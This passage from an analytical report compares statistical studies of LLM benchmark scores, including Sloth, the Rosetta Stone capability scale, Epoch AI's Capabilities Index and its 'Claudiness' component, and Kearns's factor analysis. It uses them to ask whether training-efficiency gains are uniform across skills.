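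*Sloth*, by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), makes the separate skills explicit. It covers 12 benchmarks from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and models each skill as

skill = a_family + b1 × log(size) + b2 × log(text) + b3 × log(size) × log(text)

Here "text" is the number of training tokens. The b terms are the same for all families but differ between skills, and each family has its own starting level, a, on each skill. Dividing the difference between two families' starting levels on a skill by the effect of scale on that skill gives separate multipliers for reasoning, knowledge and instruction following.

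In *Sloth*, Maia Polo and colleagues found that reasoning depended mainly on model size and little on the amount of training text, while knowledge depended more on text. This seems to contradict Roberts and colleagues' finding that knowledge tests favour larger models, but the knowledge skill in *Sloth* is based largely on tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which cover everyday situations rather than obscure facts.

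Instruction-tuned models scored much higher on instruction following than the base models they came from, while their scores on the other two skills changed far less. InstructGPT's gains were uneven in the same way, but this result covers a much larger set of models. The instruction-following score depends heavily on one benchmark, IFEval, so the analysis can't separate a general ability to follow instructions from practice on the kind of instruction that IFEval contains.

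### One scale for every benchmark

The Rosetta Stone paper takes the opposite approach and gives each model a single number. Ho and colleagues fit

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the S-curve, C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Nobody has run every model on every test, and the 1,324 available scores fill only about a fifth of the table. Models with scores on at least four benchmarks link the tests together, which puts a model from 2023 and one from 2025 on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-4 then comes out at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

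To turn this into a saving in compute, they assume that capability rises with the natural logarithm of training compute F:

C_m = k × ln(F) + b

The constant k is the effect of scale, and b is the quality of the methods. Three Llama families, each trained with one recipe at four sizes, give an average k of 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year for frontier models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with no change in methods would have taken roughly 500 times the compute.

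| Family used for the effect of scale | k | Yearly saving in training compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2–10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1–10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7–50 |

The estimate is five times as high with Llama 3.1 as with Llama 2, mainly because Llama 3.1 has a shallower slope. Ho and colleagues can't explain the shallower slope and trust the Llama 3.1 family less. Estimating the slope, k, from all models at once gives 0.22 and a saving of only 2.7 times a year. That slope is probably too steep, because it also includes the effect of better methods.

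The model assumes a single capability, so it gives the same saving on every benchmark, and none of this spread is evidence of differences between skills. The robustness tests don't check for such differences either. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time, and the frontier's yearly rise stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the fits. Random sets mix the subjects, so fast progress in mathematics and slow progress in recall would average out in each one.

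In another check, Ho and colleagues compared 9 recent benchmarks that major developers report in their announcements with 10 that they don't. Models' capability was 0.12 higher on the reported ones. A random division of the benchmarks would often produce a gap that large (the average p-value was 0.22), so this isn't significant evidence that developers train for the tests they advertise. It doesn't rule out an effect either, and at a k of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 is equivalent to doubling training compute.

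### The Bayesian version of the index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models (Epoch AI, *Included benchmarks*). Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, revised its statistical method in November. The new version estimates a range of plausible values for each model, whereas the original calculated a single best fit. Each benchmark now has its own noise level as well as its own difficulty and slope (Epoch AI, *Methodology*), so erratic benchmarks have less influence.

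That page also shows how much slopes differ. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, but going from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Raw percentages can therefore rise much faster on ARC-AGI even if a single ability determines scores on both tests.

The revision still assumes a single capability, so its intervals don't include the error from treating different skills as one. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. The intervals also depend on technical choices, such as the handling of perfect scores, which Tim H (2026) objects to in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. The statistical model can't accept a score of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI replaces it with 99.9%. That is 6.9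 in logits, whereas 99% would be 4.6, and the data give no reason to prefer either value.

### The second component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) looks for patterns in benchmark scores that a single number misses. It uses the data behind the index, restricted to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component captures about half the variance, and the benchmarks that contribute most to it all have positive weights. The second is only borderline significant in a parallel analysis, and the rest are no larger than noise would produce.

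| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | office tasks in a simulated firm | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | using a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | using a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
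| VideoMME | understanding video | −0.35 |

High scorers on this component are good at working through long tasks on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics than their overall level would suggest. It was named "Claudiness" because the top five models were all Claude models from Anthropic, while the bottom five were all from OpenAI. The analysis had no information about who made each model, so this split is better evidence that the component reflects something real than the borderline significance test is. The residuals in the Rosetta Stone paper fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, where Gemini models did well.

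Epoch AI filled in each missing score with a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar models. Averaging smooths out most of the peculiarities of individual models, so filling gaps this way probably makes the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

Epoch AI then offers two possible explanations for why one component dominates. In the "deep" explanation, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and anything that raises it helps everywhere. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate and take separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them. The table of scores would look much the same under either explanation.

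Efficiency gains would be uniform across skills in the deep world. In the contingent world, a technique could have a huge effect on one skill and none on the others, and the general factor would only reflect that developers apply many techniques together. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on long programming tasks didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. The uneven gains from single techniques such as Toolformer are much stronger evidence for the contingent world.

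### What remains after removing size

A general factor is weak evidence about efficiency gains if it mostly reflects compute. Epoch AI's figures illustrate this difficulty. It found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks with sparse data over a long period will have higher correlations, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. The correlations also compare only rankings, and Zhu's price index changed substantially while the ranking of models hardly changed.

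Kearns's master's thesis at the University of Oxford came closest to removing the effect of model size from the scores. It used 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and their scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning puzzles. Kearns fitted an S-curve to each task's scores, with the logarithm of parameter count as the only predictor, and analysed the remaining variation. Size explained between 12% of the variation (on "Web of lies", a logic puzzle about who is telling the truth) and 52% (on "Ruin names", about humorous misspellings).

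| | Raw scores | After removing parameter count |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation between tasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Size of the largest component, out of 19 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Components larger than chance | 5 | 6 |

Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale, but the table supports a weaker claim. The largest component falls from about 62% of the variance to 49%, so most of it remains. Some of what remains must still reflect compute, because two models of the same size can differ tenfold in how much text they trained on. The rest is presumably the broad effect of better data and methods, which is what a uniform efficiency gain would look like.

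Kearns's main argument rests on a different comparison, between two factor models. A standard model of the raw scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks share. A model that included parameter count and converted the scores to logits produced two large factors, with 41% and 36%. But converting to logits without including parameter count gave almost the same result, 41% and 37%, so the split came mostly from the conversion. The two factors may also correlate with each other, in which case a general ability could still contribute to both.

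The factors may partly be levels of difficulty rather than skills. One rises at small model sizes and covers counting and simple parsing, another rises at larger sizes and covers sarcasm and logical deduction, and a third appears mostly in the largest models and covers puzzles with many steps to track. Tasks that become solvable at about the same size will have correlated scores even if they have nothing else in common. A difference in difficulty doesn't by itself make compute-equivalent gains differ.

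A prediction test gives clearer support for broad efficiency. Kearns held out one task at a time, estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the best fifth of scores on the held-out task. The average squared error was 3.56 when size was the only predictor, 1.47 with Ruan and colleagues' components, and 1.16 with Kearns's factors. The last two don't differ significantly, and a single task accounts for about 70% of the gap between them. A model's scores on other tasks predict its performance far better than its size does, so good recipes evidently help on many reasoning tasks at once.

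### Small residuals and large multipliers

Defenders of a single scale can reply that what it leaves out is small and partly noise. Epoch AI's second component barely passes the significance test, and Kearns's sixth is only slightly larger than chance would produce. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single number explains 81% of the variation on average. That is accurate enough for ranking models or following the general trend.

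It is less reassuring for multipliers, because a small share of the variance can correspond to a large factor in compute, as it did in the invented example. The single-capability model's prediction is off by about 10 percentage points for a typical score. With the slopes in the current index, going from 50% to 60% takes about 5 index points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. The Rosetta Stone paper's k converts these to factors of roughly 3 and 1.5 in training compute. A model that scored 10 percentage points above its prediction on WeirdML and 10 below on ARC-AGI would look nearly 5 times as efficient on WeirdML as on ARC-AGI. That difference is almost as large as the factor of 6 that Ho and colleagues estimate for a year of progress.

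Only part of that difference would reflect skill. With a standard error of 3 points, typical of a test with a few hundred questions, sampling error would account for about a tenth of the squared misses. Much of the rest could come from how the scores were collected, since many are from outside sources that used different prompts and tools for different models. The misses therefore put a rough upper limit on ordinary variation between models. They are consistent with gains that differ several-fold between benchmarks, but they don't support typical differences of thousands of times.

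That limit applies only to the skills that the benchmarks cover and to finished models, which combine many techniques. The 19 tasks Kearns analysed are reasoning puzzles. None tests the recall of obscure facts, the skill with the strongest reason to expect slow progress, because storage capacity limits it. A factor analysis of these tasks would therefore give the same result whether or not recall had improved.
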